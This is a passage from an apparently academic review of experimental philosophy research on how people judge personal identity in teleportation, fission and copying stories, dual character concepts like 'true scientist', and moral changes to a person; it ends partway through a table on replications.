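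*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* favours the idea that people think a person needs very little to survive. They may believe in a soul that can continue without any particular memories or body, or they may think that either psychology or a body is enough. Belief in souls is common. Protzko and colleagues' participants tended to agree that mind and body are distinct, averaging 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and most people believe in some kind of life after death. But the survival experiments did not include questions about souls, and a participant who took "survive" to mean "stay alive" could say that the person survived without believing in a soul.

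The researchers also suggest that people may combine this minimal concept with two others, one tied to psychology and responsibility and one they use to keep track of each other's bodies. This could explain why most people said they survived everything, but fewer said so when an operation failed. With three concepts, however, the theory can fit almost any pattern of answers unless the researchers say in advance which concept a question will bring to mind.

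In everyday practice, people seem to require little to count someone as the same person, at least when there is only one candidate. Tierney and colleagues cite the philosopher David Shoemaker's example of a woman whose brain injury has completely changed her psychology. People still treat her as the owner of her car, her husband's wife and her parents' daughter. Nobody else has a claim to be her, so they never have to decide whether her body or her mind makes her the same person.

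## Who is the original after teleportation or copying?

After a brain swap, one man has John's mind and another has his body, so people can choose which man is John by deciding whether mind or body matters more. A machine that copies people can remove this basis for choosing, because both candidates may have the same memories and character, and bodies that are exactly alike.

### Parfit's teleporter

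The British philosopher Derek Parfit popularized the best-known story of this kind in the 1980s. As he tells it in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells, then radios the information to Mars. A machine there builds an exact copy of his body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button on Earth and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think that Parfit has travelled to Mars very fast, while others think that he died on Earth and the man on Mars is only a replica. Surveys show that philosophers disagree about this too.

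Later in the story, Parfit uses a new scanner that doesn't destroy him. He walks out of the cubicle on Earth and learns that his replica is already on Mars, and that the scanner has damaged his own heart, so he will die within days. He can talk to the replica on a screen. The replica now seems obviously to be someone else, since he feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself and will outlive him by forty years. But a machine made this replica in the same way as the earlier ones, so if he isn't Parfit, it is hard to see why they were.

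In fission, one individual has two equally good successors, as when surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit concludes that if this happened to him, neither of the resulting people would be him, but dividing would still be about as good as ordinary survival. He thinks that once you know how much of your body and psychology a future person will have, there is nothing left to find out about whether that person will be you. He compares this to asking whether a club that stopped meeting is the same club as one started later with the same name and rules. We can call the later club the old one or a new one without being mistaken.

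In *You Survive Teletransportation*, Hidalgo argues that teleportation does not differ from ordinary survival in any way that matters, so anyone who survives ordinary life would also survive teleportation. But he adds that his argument may show that people have little self-interested reason to care about surviving.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that such stories can teach us much, because people developed their words for situations they actually encounter, and nobody has encountered a replica. Parfit replied that the stories arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves rather than words. The experiments below test whether other people share the beliefs he had in mind.

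### Why one person can't be two

Hobbes's argument about the two ships applies to people too. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) give the example of an academic and an entertainer who are each said to be the boy in an old photograph. If both were the boy, they would have to be one man, because identity is transitive. But they can leave the room by different doors and think different thoughts. Similarity isn't transitive, so the boy may look like both men even if the men don't look much like each other.

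Courts rely on the same reasoning. In the sixteenth century, a Frenchman called Arnaud du Tilh posed as Martin Guerre, who was away at war, and lived with Guerre's wife for three years. When Guerre came back, the court assumed that only one of the men could be him and sentenced du Tilh to death.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a rule in 1981 that never allows the answer "both". He called it the closest continuer theory, and Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, set it out as a series of decisions:

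1. Find everything that exists later and continues the original in some way. If there is nothing, the original no longer exists.
2. Score how closely each candidate continues the original, and discard any that fall below a threshold. If none are left, the original no longer exists.
3. If one of the remaining candidates is clearly the closest, it is the original. If the best candidates tie, none of them is, and the original no longer exists.

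The score is a weighted sum:

closeness = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each c is a score for how well the candidate continues the original in one respect, such as memory or body, and each w is that respect's weight. The table applies the rule to four stories, with invented scores and a threshold of 50.

| Story | Scores | Who is Parfit afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars | Mars 80 | The man on Mars |
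| The scanner leaves him alive and builds a replica on Mars | Earth 100, Mars 80 | The man on Earth |
| The scanner destroys his body and builds replicas on Mars and Venus | Mars 80, Venus 80 | Nobody |
| The scanner destroys his body and makes a wax figure on Mars | Mars 5 | Nobody |

The rule has the odd consequence that the man on Mars is Parfit in the first story but not in the second or third, even though he is exactly the same in all three. Whether he is Parfit depends on what happens on another planet.

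Nozick did not specify the weights. He thought people could weigh the respects differently when deciding which future person would be them, and that each of their answers could be correct. Someone who cares a lot about keeping her body might score any replica at 40, in which case she would die whenever she used the teleporter.

### Derek hugs his wife and his mother

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Weaver and Turri reported six experiments on whether people accept that one person can't be in two places at once. In the first, 100 Americans read about Derek, who lives on Earth in 2450. Half read that he uses a teleporter to visit his wife on Venus, while a delivery person visits his mother on Mars. The others read that he asks to visit both women, and that a figure steps out of a machine on each planet and gets a hug. His house on Earth is then empty.

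In the version with one traveller, 86 percent said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother, so most people treated the teleporter as a way of travelling. In the version with two travellers, 70 percent said that Derek hugged both women. But when Weaver and Turri then asked the same people to tick every place where Derek was, only 56 percent ticked both Venus and Mars. So at least seven of the 50 people in this group said that Derek hugged both women but did not place him on both planets.

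The other experiments tested possible objections. The second used a brain transplant instead, in case people were just accepting a familiar science fiction device. The third left out the hugs and greetings, because the women's delight might have influenced readers' answers. The table shows the results for the versions in which two men appear.

| What happens to Derek | People | He did both things | He was in both places |
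|---|---|---|---|
| Visits his wife and his mother | 50 | 70% | 56% |
| Gets half his brain in each of two new bodies | 51 | 73% | 51% |
| Fetches clothes or children from two planets | 101 | 78% | 81% |
| Fetches clothes after resting for a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% |
| Fetches clothes after his weight changes on each planet | 100 | 77% | 88% |
| Fetches clothes, in a shorter story with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% |

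Weaver and Turri conclude that the everyday concept of a person allows someone to be in two places at once, even for a week. But in the last four stories, the two men step back into the machines and a single man arrives on Earth, holding a shirt in one hand and trousers in the other. Parfit thought that such a reunion matters. He imagined splitting his mind for ten minutes in an exam to try two methods at once, then reuniting it to write down the better answer, and he thought it would be natural to say that he had done both calculations. He objected to saying the same about two separate bodies that go on living apart. In the experiment with the week-long rest, the two bodies are separate for a time but end up as one man.

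In the last four experiments, the question about places also changed to whether Derek was on each planet "at any point in the story". Someone could say yes to both if she imagined him going to one and then the other. The final story rules this out by putting both arrivals at 2:01 pm. But even in its control version, in which a maid fetched the trousers, 19 percent put Derek on both planets, so some answers were probably careless.

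### Dividing money between successors

Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 people to imagine that an accident in hyperspace was about to split them into two people. Each of five things (body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions) would go to only one of the two, and the other would get a substitute from a random person of the same age and gender. The study covered all 32 ways of dividing the five things, and each participant read about one.

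In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 of compensation between the successors. They most often gave each the same amount, but tended to give more to a successor who had their memories or their personality. The shares differed more when one successor had both, while over half of the participants split the money roughly equally when each successor had one.

Equal splits in this study, which De Freitas and Rips describe as an apparent violation of transitivity, are weak evidence of one because people can give money to someone without thinking they are that person. Some participants said they wanted to be fair, and 87 said they were making up for what the successors had lost. The size of the larger share was only weakly correlated (0.27) with how strongly people identified with the successor they felt closest to.

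The second study made fairness less relevant by replacing the compensation with an inheritance that only one successor could receive. Memory now mattered most. A successor with the participant's memories had about 9.5 times the odds of being chosen, and one with the participant's personality had 3.7 times the odds. Body and friends mattered a little, and possessions made no reliable difference. People found the choice harder when memory and personality had gone to different successors, as we would expect if they were comparing nearly equal scores.

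On average, participants in both studies leaned towards disagreeing with the statement "You are two people after the incident". In the first study, a minority agreed strongly, while a larger group disagreed strongly. Some people said that they no longer existed, which is Nozick's view of what happens when two candidates tie for being the original. A few said both that they no longer existed and that they were two people.

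### Copying someone who is still there

De Freitas and Rips suspected that people say "both" mainly when they have no reason to prefer either candidate. In their first experiment, 350 people imagined scientists making a perfect copy of them in a laboratory. Participants then answered "who do you believe is you?" by choosing the original, the copy, both or neither.

When the original was still alive and the story described the copy from outside, 87 percent chose the original and 13 percent chose both. De Freitas and Rips then varied whether the scientists killed the original just before the copy woke up, and whether the story described waking up as the copy. In that description, you look back at your old body and feel that you are "here, in the copy's body".

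Across the whole experiment, 33 percent chose the copy when they read the description of waking up, compared with 6 percent when they didn't. The share choosing "both" rose from 13 to 25 percent. Killing the original had a smaller effect, raising the share who chose the copy from 15 to 24 percent.

The description almost tells readers that they have moved, so it isn't surprising that more of them said so. A second experiment used weaker versions of the description, and the original was dead in all of them. The table compares the results with those of the matching group from the first experiment, who read about the copy only from an outside perspective.

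| What people read about the copy | Chose the copy | Chose both |
|---|---|---|
| Its traits are the same as yours | 11% | 13% |
| Imagine that you are the copy, seeing through its eyes | 26% | 15% |
| It feels just like you, as if you had switched bodies | 22% | 27% |
| The full description of waking up | 29% | 32% |

Asking people to imagine being the copy seems to have been enough to make some of them identify with it, although the facts of the story stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the first group took part in a different experiment.

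The top row is evidence against the idea that people follow Nozick's rule with a low threshold. The original was dead and the copy was perfect, but 76 percent still chose the original or neither. By contrast, most of Weaver and Turri's participants accepted that a single Derek rebuilt on Venus was Derek. Among other differences, Weaver and Turri's story presents the copying as a journey Derek wants to make, while in the other story scientists copy you and then kill you. These descriptions may affect people's answers more than the physical facts do.

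People may also doubt that copying a body copies the whole mind. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, participants thought a duplicate of someone's body was less likely to keep the person's thoughts than their emotions and actions. In earlier research, children expected a copy of a hamster to share fewer of the original's mental properties than of its bodily ones. Readers who have this doubt may not believe a story that describes the copy as perfect.

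In a third experiment, 176 people first read that the original was dead, along with the full description of waking up as the copy. They then read that the scientists had brought the original back to life. The share who identified with the copy alone fell from 32 to 16 percent. Of those who had first chosen the copy, 41 percent switched to "both", 34 percent stayed with the copy, and 23 percent switched to the original. De Freitas and Rips conclude that the revived original competes with the copy to be the only one people identify with. This fits the people who switched to the original, but not those who switched to "both" or stayed with the copy.

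### Two new people and no original

De Freitas and Rips next tested fission, in which neither candidate has an advantage. In their story, Derek's teleporter builds one person at his friend's house and one at his relative's house, leaving his own house empty. Of the 138 people asked who Derek was at the end, 62 percent answered "both persons". Another 131 people read that both persons go back to Derek's house that evening, where his wife is getting ready for bed. Asked who can get into bed with her, 57 percent answered "both persons".

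De Freitas and Rips argue that people are less willing to say "both" once they think about its practical consequences. The difference was statistically reliable in their analysis, which also took the other answers into account, but a gap of five percentage points between groups of this size could easily be chance. It seems more important that most people still said "both" even when that answer had an awkward consequence. The only options were one person, the other person, both, and "I am not sure". Anyone who agreed with Parfit and Nozick that neither is Derek could not say so, and some of them may have chosen "both" instead.

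The last experiment was about what people can imagine. Participants read that they themselves had stepped out at both houses. They rated the statement "I exist at both houses at the same time" from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), and the average was 71. Others first tried to imagine experiencing both houses at once, and their average was 78. This second group also chose the picture that best showed what they had managed to imagine:

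- 26 percent chose two consciousnesses seeing the world at the same time.
- 30 percent chose one consciousness watching the two scenes side by side, as on a split screen.
- 24 percent chose one consciousness flipping back and forth.
- 19 percent chose one consciousness seeing the two scenes on top of each other.

De Freitas and Rips infer that people who say "both" don't represent themselves as two people at once. But we should expect people to imagine fission from a single point of view even if they really would be both successors. In Parfit's exam, he is unaware in each half of his mind of what he is thinking in the other, so he never experiences both at once. People who imagined a single consciousness agreed with the statement at least as strongly (averages of 80 to 82) as those who imagined two (71), so the ability to picture two viewpoints at once wasn't what led them to agree.

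### What do people mean by "both"?

Similarity can't be the whole explanation. The laboratory copy was also perfectly similar to the original, yet only 13 percent of people said "both" when the original was alive and they read about the copy from an outsider's perspective. Similarity may still explain some of the answers, particularly since "the same person" can mean a person of the same sort.

Some people who say they are both the original and the copy may mean that they were first one and then the other. De Freitas and Rips suggest this for those who read what waking up as the copy was like, since "I was the original, and now I'm the copy" sensibly summarizes that story. This explanation works less well for fission, where both successors appear at the same moment. People could still identify with each successor in turn as they imagine the two houses, just as someone can look around a room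 and feel that she sees all of it at once.

De Freitas and Rips also suggest that "both" may mean that each candidate would be the original if the other weren't there. This reading best explains why people rarely answer "both" when the original is still alive but often do when two equal successors replace him. On this view, people apply most of Nozick's rule but accept both candidates in a tie instead of rejecting both. Many of Dranseika's readers may have done the same with the two boats.

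A similar explanation may apply to objects. Zeng and Rips, in *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity* (2025), showed 58 students objects that had split in two, such as a tube for pole jumping that had become two shorter tubes. They told the students that the question was about identity, not the kind of similarity twins have. The students rated how likely each half was to be the original, and gave higher ratings to halves that still worked. They seldom rated any half as very unlikely to be the original, even when it no longer worked. But someone who thinks only one half is the original, and doesn't know which, could also give both a middling rating.

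Some people may still believe that one man can be in two places. When Weaver and Turri asked whether "the same person" had fetched the shirt and the trousers in the story about resting, 82 percent agreed at least somewhat, but by then the two men had become one again. A better test would be to leave them apart and ask how many people there are, as Schwenkler and colleagues did in the story about the brain injury. If someone says that both men are Derek and answers "one", they think he is in two places, but if they answer "two", they may just mean that he has turned into two people.

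Even that second answer needn't break transitivity. A four-dimensionalist, who thinks of a person as extended through time, can say that two people existed all along and shared a body until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Few participants probably had this theory in mind, but the answer "both" is compatible with it.

### Digital copies

A newer paper, *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, asks whether a computer program that imitates a particular person could give people some of what they want from a longer life. It starts from Parfit's view that what matters is how someone's present memories, beliefs, desires and personality are connected to those of a future individual, not whether the two are the same person. On this view, someone could have reason to care about a digital successor without believing that it would be her.

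*Identity from the Outside* (2026) proposes experiments on AI copies of people's personalities. It divides "is this the same person?" into three questions. The experiments would vary who the judges are and how long and how deeply they interact with a copy. The paper predicts that what a person knows and how she sounds will be easier to copy than the fact that things have been at stake for her. These plans and predictions don't yet show how people judge such copies.

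De Freitas and Rips expect that people will not regard digital clones as identical to themselves. Their laboratory story supports this for a copy made while the original is alive, especially since today's programs copy far less of a person than the scientists in the story did. But the copy's viewpoint affected people's answers, which suggests that those answers could change if a program described, in the first person, what it was like to wake up as them.

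## Do moral values affect what people say a thing is?

In the cases so far, people mostly had to weigh facts, such as what a liquid consists of or which man has John's memories. With some words, they also seem to consider whether a thing lives up to a value. Take Greg, who earns his living from paintings that hang in galleries and museums. He doesn't care whether they are beautiful or original, and he follows the latest art-world fashions to make lots of money. Someone might call Greg an artist because of what he does all day, but still say he isn't really one.

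Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman used Greg's story in experiments they published in 2013. They proposed that "artist" expresses a dual character concept, which has two separate criteria, so something can fit the concept in one sense but not in another. One criterion is a set of concrete features, and the other is an abstract value those features usually serve. For "scientist", the features include running experiments and writing papers, and the value is the pursuit of empirical knowledge.

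### Two statements about a scientist

In *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, Phillips and Plunkett (2023) describe research in which participants read stories like that of George, whose employer pays him to run experiments and analyse data, but who has no interest in finding the correct answers. Participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that ultimately, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. Tobia and colleagues later used similar wording to ask about water.

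| Type of concept | Example | "In a sense it is" | "Ultimately it isn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual character | A scientist who doesn't care about the truth | Slight agreement | Slight agreement |
| Ordinary | A pharmacist who doesn't care about medicine | Agreement | Disagreement |
| Natural kind | A striped zoo animal with a donkey's DNA | Disagreement | Agreement |

Knobe writes in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that people also think it makes sense to combine the two statements in one sentence about a friend or a poem, but not about a second cousin or a table of contents. A simpler sign, according to Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021) in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, is that "true artist" sounds natural and "true bus driver" doesn't.

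*Dual Character Art Concepts* adds "Christian" and "gangster" to the list. Speakers needn't share the value involved, since someone who disapproves of crime can still say that a soft-hearted gangster isn't a true gangster. *Jack is a True Scientist* argues that the value is a commitment to fulfil an idealised function. If so, George lacks commitment rather than success, and a clumsy researcher who badly wants to know the truth but never discovers anything could still be a scientist in the deeper sense.

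Knobe distinguishes living up to a category's values from resembling its members. Scientists don't fully live up to their own ideals, so a reformed science might come closer to what present-day science is really about, even though nothing can be more similar to present-day science than present-day science itself.

Newman and Knobe have proposed that a value of this sort can serve as an essence. A tiger's essence is supposed to cause its stripes, whereas a value connects features that serve it. For example, running experiments and writing papers belong together because both serve the pursuit of knowledge, and a person who does both without caring about knowledge seems to lack what matters most in a scientist. Other researchers connect these values with purposes, such as those Rose and Nichols think people see in bees.

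### When a table of contents isn't one

Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual character concepts are a special type. They wrote new stories for 20 ordinary terms that should not lead people to say that something fits the term in a sense but ultimately doesn't. In one story, Laura translates a Chinese book so badly that her table of contents lists the wrong titles and page numbers. Across such stories, average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 was 55 that the term applied in a sense and 62 that it ultimately didn't. People's judgments about the useless table of contents were similar to their earlier judgments about an insincere scientist.

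Phillips and Plunkett also wrote stories in which participants agreed that a word like "soldier" applied and rejected the statement that it ultimately didn't. In one, Darryl, a soldier on deployment, takes criticism badly, has a poor sense of direction and picks fights with his comrades. This result is easier to reconcile with dual character concepts, because Darryl may be a bad soldier who is still committed to what soldiers are for.

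The original stories caused more trouble. When Phillips and Plunkett repeated them and looked at the ten terms separately, the average answers differed greatly:

- For "comedian", "mentor", "argument" and "minister", people mostly said that the term didn't apply.
- For "criminal", "artist" and "theory", they mostly said that it did.
- Only for "friend" did they clearly agree with both statements.

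On average, participants in this replication counted Greg as an artist. The slight agreement with both statements came largely from averaging the ratings for different words.

Phillips and Plunkett add that people accepted both statements in only 15 percent of individual answers about the supposed dual character terms, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary terms. This comparison is unfair because it includes their new stories, which they wrote to encourage people to accept both statements for ordinary terms and to discourage it for the others.

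### An artist for tax purposes

When a rule contains an everyday word, someone has to decide what the word covers. If a park bans vehicles, a warden may have to decide whether the ban applies to an ambulance or a child's pedal car, and may think about what the ban is for.

Phillips and Plunkett tested whether the purpose of a classification affects people's judgments. They put each of the ten original stories in two settings. In one, artists gossiping in a café ask whether Greg counts as an artist. In the other, Greg is a new client of a firm of tax attorneys, some of whom specialise in the tax laws for artists and musicians, and the firm must decide whether he counts as an artist in order to choose his attorney. The table shows how far 100 participants agreed, from 0 to 100, with plain statements such as "Greg is an artist", averaged across all ten terms.

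| Setting | The term applies | The term doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| The value matters, as in the café | 54 | 49 |
| The value doesn't matter, as at the tax firm | 59 | 41 |

Greg is the same in both settings, but tax attorneys care how he earns his money, not whether he loves art. The effect was modest, and the evidence for it may be weaker than it looks. Phillips and Plunkett report "p < .001" for the difference between the settings, but their chi-squared value of 4.293 with one degree of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04.

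The experiment also provides little evidence about how moral pressure affects the way people apply a rule, since nothing terrible happens if Greg gets the wrong attorney. Moral considerations could matter more when someone has gained a status unfairly. Knobe's *In a Deeper Sense* suggests that people may then say that, in a deeper sense, the term does not apply. They might say this of a president who rigged the election. Anyone applying a rule about presidents would then have to decide which sense the rule uses.

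### Is Jim still Jim without a conscience?

Values may also affect whether people think an individual is still the same. Philosophers who tie personal identity to the mind have mostly focused on memory. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) compared memory with other parts of the mind in five experiments.

In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, whose surgeons replace damaged parts of his brain after a car accident. Participants rated the statement that the patient is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he had lost his memories and also when he had lost his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience, the only average on the "not Jim" side of the midpoint. In that group, 61 percent explained their answer by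 saying that morality itself gives a person his identity.

In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each remove one trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 percent. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. But ratings for different memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53 percent, compared with 22 for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 percent, more than most of the moral traits, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19. Perhaps people give weight to whatever affects relationships, and morality is a large part of that.

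Later, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten personality traits. They chose honesty 89 percent of the time it was an option, and intelligence 38 percent. Religious belief made no difference. However, the instructions said that the person's "true self" had survived, which encourages people to pick what is deepest in someone, and that may not be what makes her the same individual. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, people's beliefs about the true self have features of essentialist reasoning, such as the idea that it can't change. This fits Newman and Knobe's proposal that values can act as an essence.

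### Changes for the worse

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railroad worker. He survived, but friends said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have used his story to argue that a person stops existing if he changes enough. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) noticed that Gage had changed for the worse, and asked whether people would also say he was no longer Gage if he had improved.

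In one study, 140 people read one of two stories about a man named Phineas. In one story, he is kind and enjoys helping people, then becomes cruel. In the other, he is cruel and becomes kind. Participants then answered on a scale from 1 (agreeing with someone who thinks he is still the same person) to 7 (agreeing with someone who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Both averages are on the "same person" side, so participants tended to think Phineas had survived either change, but they were less convinced of it when he became cruel.

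Tobia's second experiment used Parfit's story about a young Russian socialist who plans to give his inherited land to the peasants. He makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later changes his mind. Years later, he asks her to release him. In the reversed version, he first opposes socialism and later wants to give the land away. The average was 3.63 when he lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he lost his anti-socialist ones.

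This is weaker evidence about identity because both positions also included a view about the promise. Participants who thought the wife should keep her word had a reason to choose "a different person" even if they didn't believe it. The experiment also treats giving the land away as the better choice, and some participants may have disagreed.

The same asymmetry appears with things that aren't people. Knobe describes an experiment by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which participants considered a paper called "Atom Dynamics" that physicists had revised. They were more inclined to say that it was no longer really "Atom Dynamics" when the physicists had cut the good parts than when they had cut the bad parts. The researchers found similar results for a university, a nation, a conference and a rock band.

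Strohminger and Nichols's results fit the asymmetry only partly. In their fifth experiment, people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes altered his true self. Becoming racist scored 74 percent and becoming cruel 71, while becoming honest or generous scored 61. However, a pill that removed psychopathy scored 74 percent and one that removed empathy 64, although losing psychopathy is presumably an improvement. People may answer differently when a question is plainly about how much someone has changed.

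### A different person or just very different?

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that these studies measure similarity. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reports their view that it makes sense to say Jim seems like a different person without his conscience, but not that his debts are forgiven or that he needs a new passport.

Schwenkler and colleagues later tested this objection. In their version of Tobia's story about a brain injury, nearly everyone counted only one person, but the ratings still showed his asymmetry, averaging 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. In a second experiment, they asked similar questions about Jim, slightly rewording the story so that it no longer implied that the patient was the original Jim. They analysed answers from 171 people. Lower ratings mean stronger agreement that the patient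 is still Jim.

| Jim's mind after surgery | Original rating | New rating | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| No moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

The ratings followed the same order as before, although the difference between memory and morality was no longer statistically reliable. But people did not count a second person when Jim lost his conscience. They could have been counting bodies, since there was only one patient, but they also strongly agreed in every version that the patient was born in Chicago, where Jim grew up.

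The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that most people think a new individual exists after a moral change. It doesn't undermine the finding that moral changes affect whether people will say "he is still Jim", and it doesn't by itself explain why the direction of change matters. Knobe argues that similarity can't explain this either, because kind and cruel are equally far apart whichever comes first. His argument isn't quite decisive, because people's similarity judgments can depend on which thing is compared to which. For example, people may find a son more like his father than the father is like his son.

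Everett and colleagues tried to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of someone close to them and a stranger. In different versions of the story, both patients then lost their memories, lost their moral conscience or lost nothing. In the first experiment, 290 people said which patient was their loved one and which should get a life-saving injection. In the second, 288 people decided whether to take one of the patients home and care for them. The table shows how many people answered "neither".

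| What the patients lost | Neither is my loved one (first) | Save neither (first) | Neither is my loved one (second) | Care for neither (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Moral conscience | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

Judgments about identity and duty don't move together very well in these experiments, although Everett and colleagues see a clear link between them in the first. When the patients in that experiment had lost their memories, more people said that neither was their loved one, yet they were no more willing to save neither. In the second experiment, the loss of conscience made no reliable difference to whom people identified as their loved one, but it made them more willing to leave both patients in hospital. People may refuse to help someone without a conscience because he no longer cares about them, rather than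 because they think he is somebody else. In the story, he shows no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture people he used to love.

Another experiment that Knobe describes, by Brian Earp and colleagues, separated the moral change more clearly from the rule. Robin signs a document refusing resuscitation if she ever reaches a certain medical condition. She then develops dementia and loses either her good moral traits or her bad ones. People were no less willing to let the document bind her doctors when she lost her good traits, as they should have been if they thought this loss made her a different individual. A moral change that affects what people call someone doesn't always affect which rules they apply to her. The abstract of *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* does report that the direction of the change affected other ethical judgments, so whether it matters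 may depend on the rule.

### Part of the concept or a distortion?

Values could influence these answers because they are part of people's concepts, or because approval and disapproval distort how people apply concepts that don't involve values. Tobia leaves both possibilities open for personal identity. If the direction of a change (for better or worse) is irrelevant to whether someone is still the same person, his results are a reason to distrust people's judgments about such stories. If the direction is relevant, the results show something about what identity is.

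One way to separate the explanations is to show each participant both versions of a story. A participant may notice that she was less willing to call Phineas the same person when he became cruel than when he became kind. If she thinks the direction of the change shouldn't matter, she can correct herself. If the value is part of her concept, she should stand by both answers. Tobia's participants each saw only one version, so they had no chance to compare their answers and revise them.

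Researchers could also test this with values that participants reject. If people deny that a merciful gangster is truly a gangster, they can't be doing so because they dislike mercy. Judgments about Phineas are harder to explain this way. If being Phineas meant living up to what he characteristically cared about, a cruel Phineas who became kind should seem just as much "not Phineas" as a kind one who became cruel. The one who became kind doesn't, so either people assume that everyone is good deep down or their approval affects what they say.

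The ratings of George are a problem for the view that "scientist" has two independent criteria. He has all the concrete features of a scientist, so on that view people should agree that he is in a sense a scientist as strongly as they agree that the indifferent pharmacist is a pharmacist. They agreed only slightly. Perhaps his insincerity made them less confident that he is a scientist even in the ordinary sense, as it would if the value distorted a single judgment.

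Phillips and Plunkett suggest a third explanation, that people associate many ideas with "artist" and the conversation determines which ones matter. On this view, values are neither a fixed part of the concept nor a mistake. A defender of dual character concepts can reply that the café and the tax firm call for different criteria. But if a bad enough translation can also lead people to say that something is a table of contents in one sense and not in another, then having two criteria doesn't set dual character concepts apart from other concepts.

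Evidence from outside questionnaires could help. Keiser argues that words like "scientist" have two related meanings, and cites as evidence that French and Spanish mark the difference. Such marking would be surprising if English speakers were only adjusting one meaning to suit each conversation. Bordonaba Plou has studied the phrases "good scientist" and "true scientist" in enTenTen20, a large collection of English texts from the web. People writing these texts chose their own words instead of judging statements that already contain "ultimately" and "truly".

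## How far do wording, order and culture move the answers?

People were a little less willing to call Phineas the same person when he became cruel than when he became kind. To judge whether such a difference is large, it helps to know how much answers vary when researchers change nothing.

### Asking the same people twice

For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg had 30 students make the same 540 category membership judgments twice, about a month apart. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, by Verheyen, White and Égré, reports that 17 percent of the answers went against the majority and that students reversed their own answers 12 percent of the time. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2006, the figures were 19 and 10 percent.

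Many of these questions were easy, such as whether a chair is furniture. For things that were neither good nor very poor examples of a category, up to about 35 percent of the answers in the 2006 experiment went against the majority, and about 18 percent changed between sessions. If everyone had had a 35 percent chance of giving the minority answer each time, nearly half of the answers would have changed. So most people who disagreed about a borderline case had a fairly settled opinion about it, although Koriat and Sorka (2015) found that people are slower and less confident on such cases.

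Psychologists had mostly assumed that people change their answers because they become stricter or more lenient, for example by requiring more physical effort before they call something a sport. Verheyen and colleagues tested whether people also switch to a different standard. Someone who thinks of sports as competitive games will accept chess and darts, while someone who thinks of them as exercise will prefer hiking. Sixty psychology students in Leuven judged 132 mostly borderline items twice, a month apart. They changed 16 percent of their answers about fish, sports and tools, and 19 percent about improvised categories such as things to rescue from a burning house.

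The researchers then used a statistical model that sorted people into two groups for each category, according to which items they accepted. Between sessions, 73 percent of students moved to the other group for at least one of the six categories, though only about a fifth moved for any one category. Some of these moves may have been ordinary wavering rather than a change of standard, although most of the students who moved clearly fitted one group in the first session and the other in the second.

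Reversals like these needn't affect a survey's overall result, because switches from yes to no can cancel out switches from no to yes. Order or wording changes the result only if it pushes many people in the same direction.

### What people read a minute earlier

The best-known evidence that order matters comes from a story about Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know why he has these thoughts and never checks them. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. The question is whether he knows that it is 104 degrees.

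In 2008, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported that participants were more willing to say that Truetemp knew the temperature if they had just read a story in which someone plainly didn't know something, and less willing if they had just read one in which someone plainly did. Philosophers often cited this as a reason to distrust such judgments. But Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, points out that the statistical evidence was weak, with p-values of 0.048, 0.043 and 0.054.

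Adrian Ziółkowski later repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and found no reliable effect of order. Ziółkowski and colleagues then ran it again with 1,626 people and got almost the same average whichever story came first. People still disagreed widely about Truetemp in these replications, and many were uncertain.

Other attempts to shift people's judgments without changing the question have had broadly similar results. The table gives some of the results Knobe collects. Where possible, it shows the effect size as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. It omits the signs.

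| What the researchers changed | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Which story people read before Truetemp | p = 0.048 | d = 0.07 (three studies combined) |
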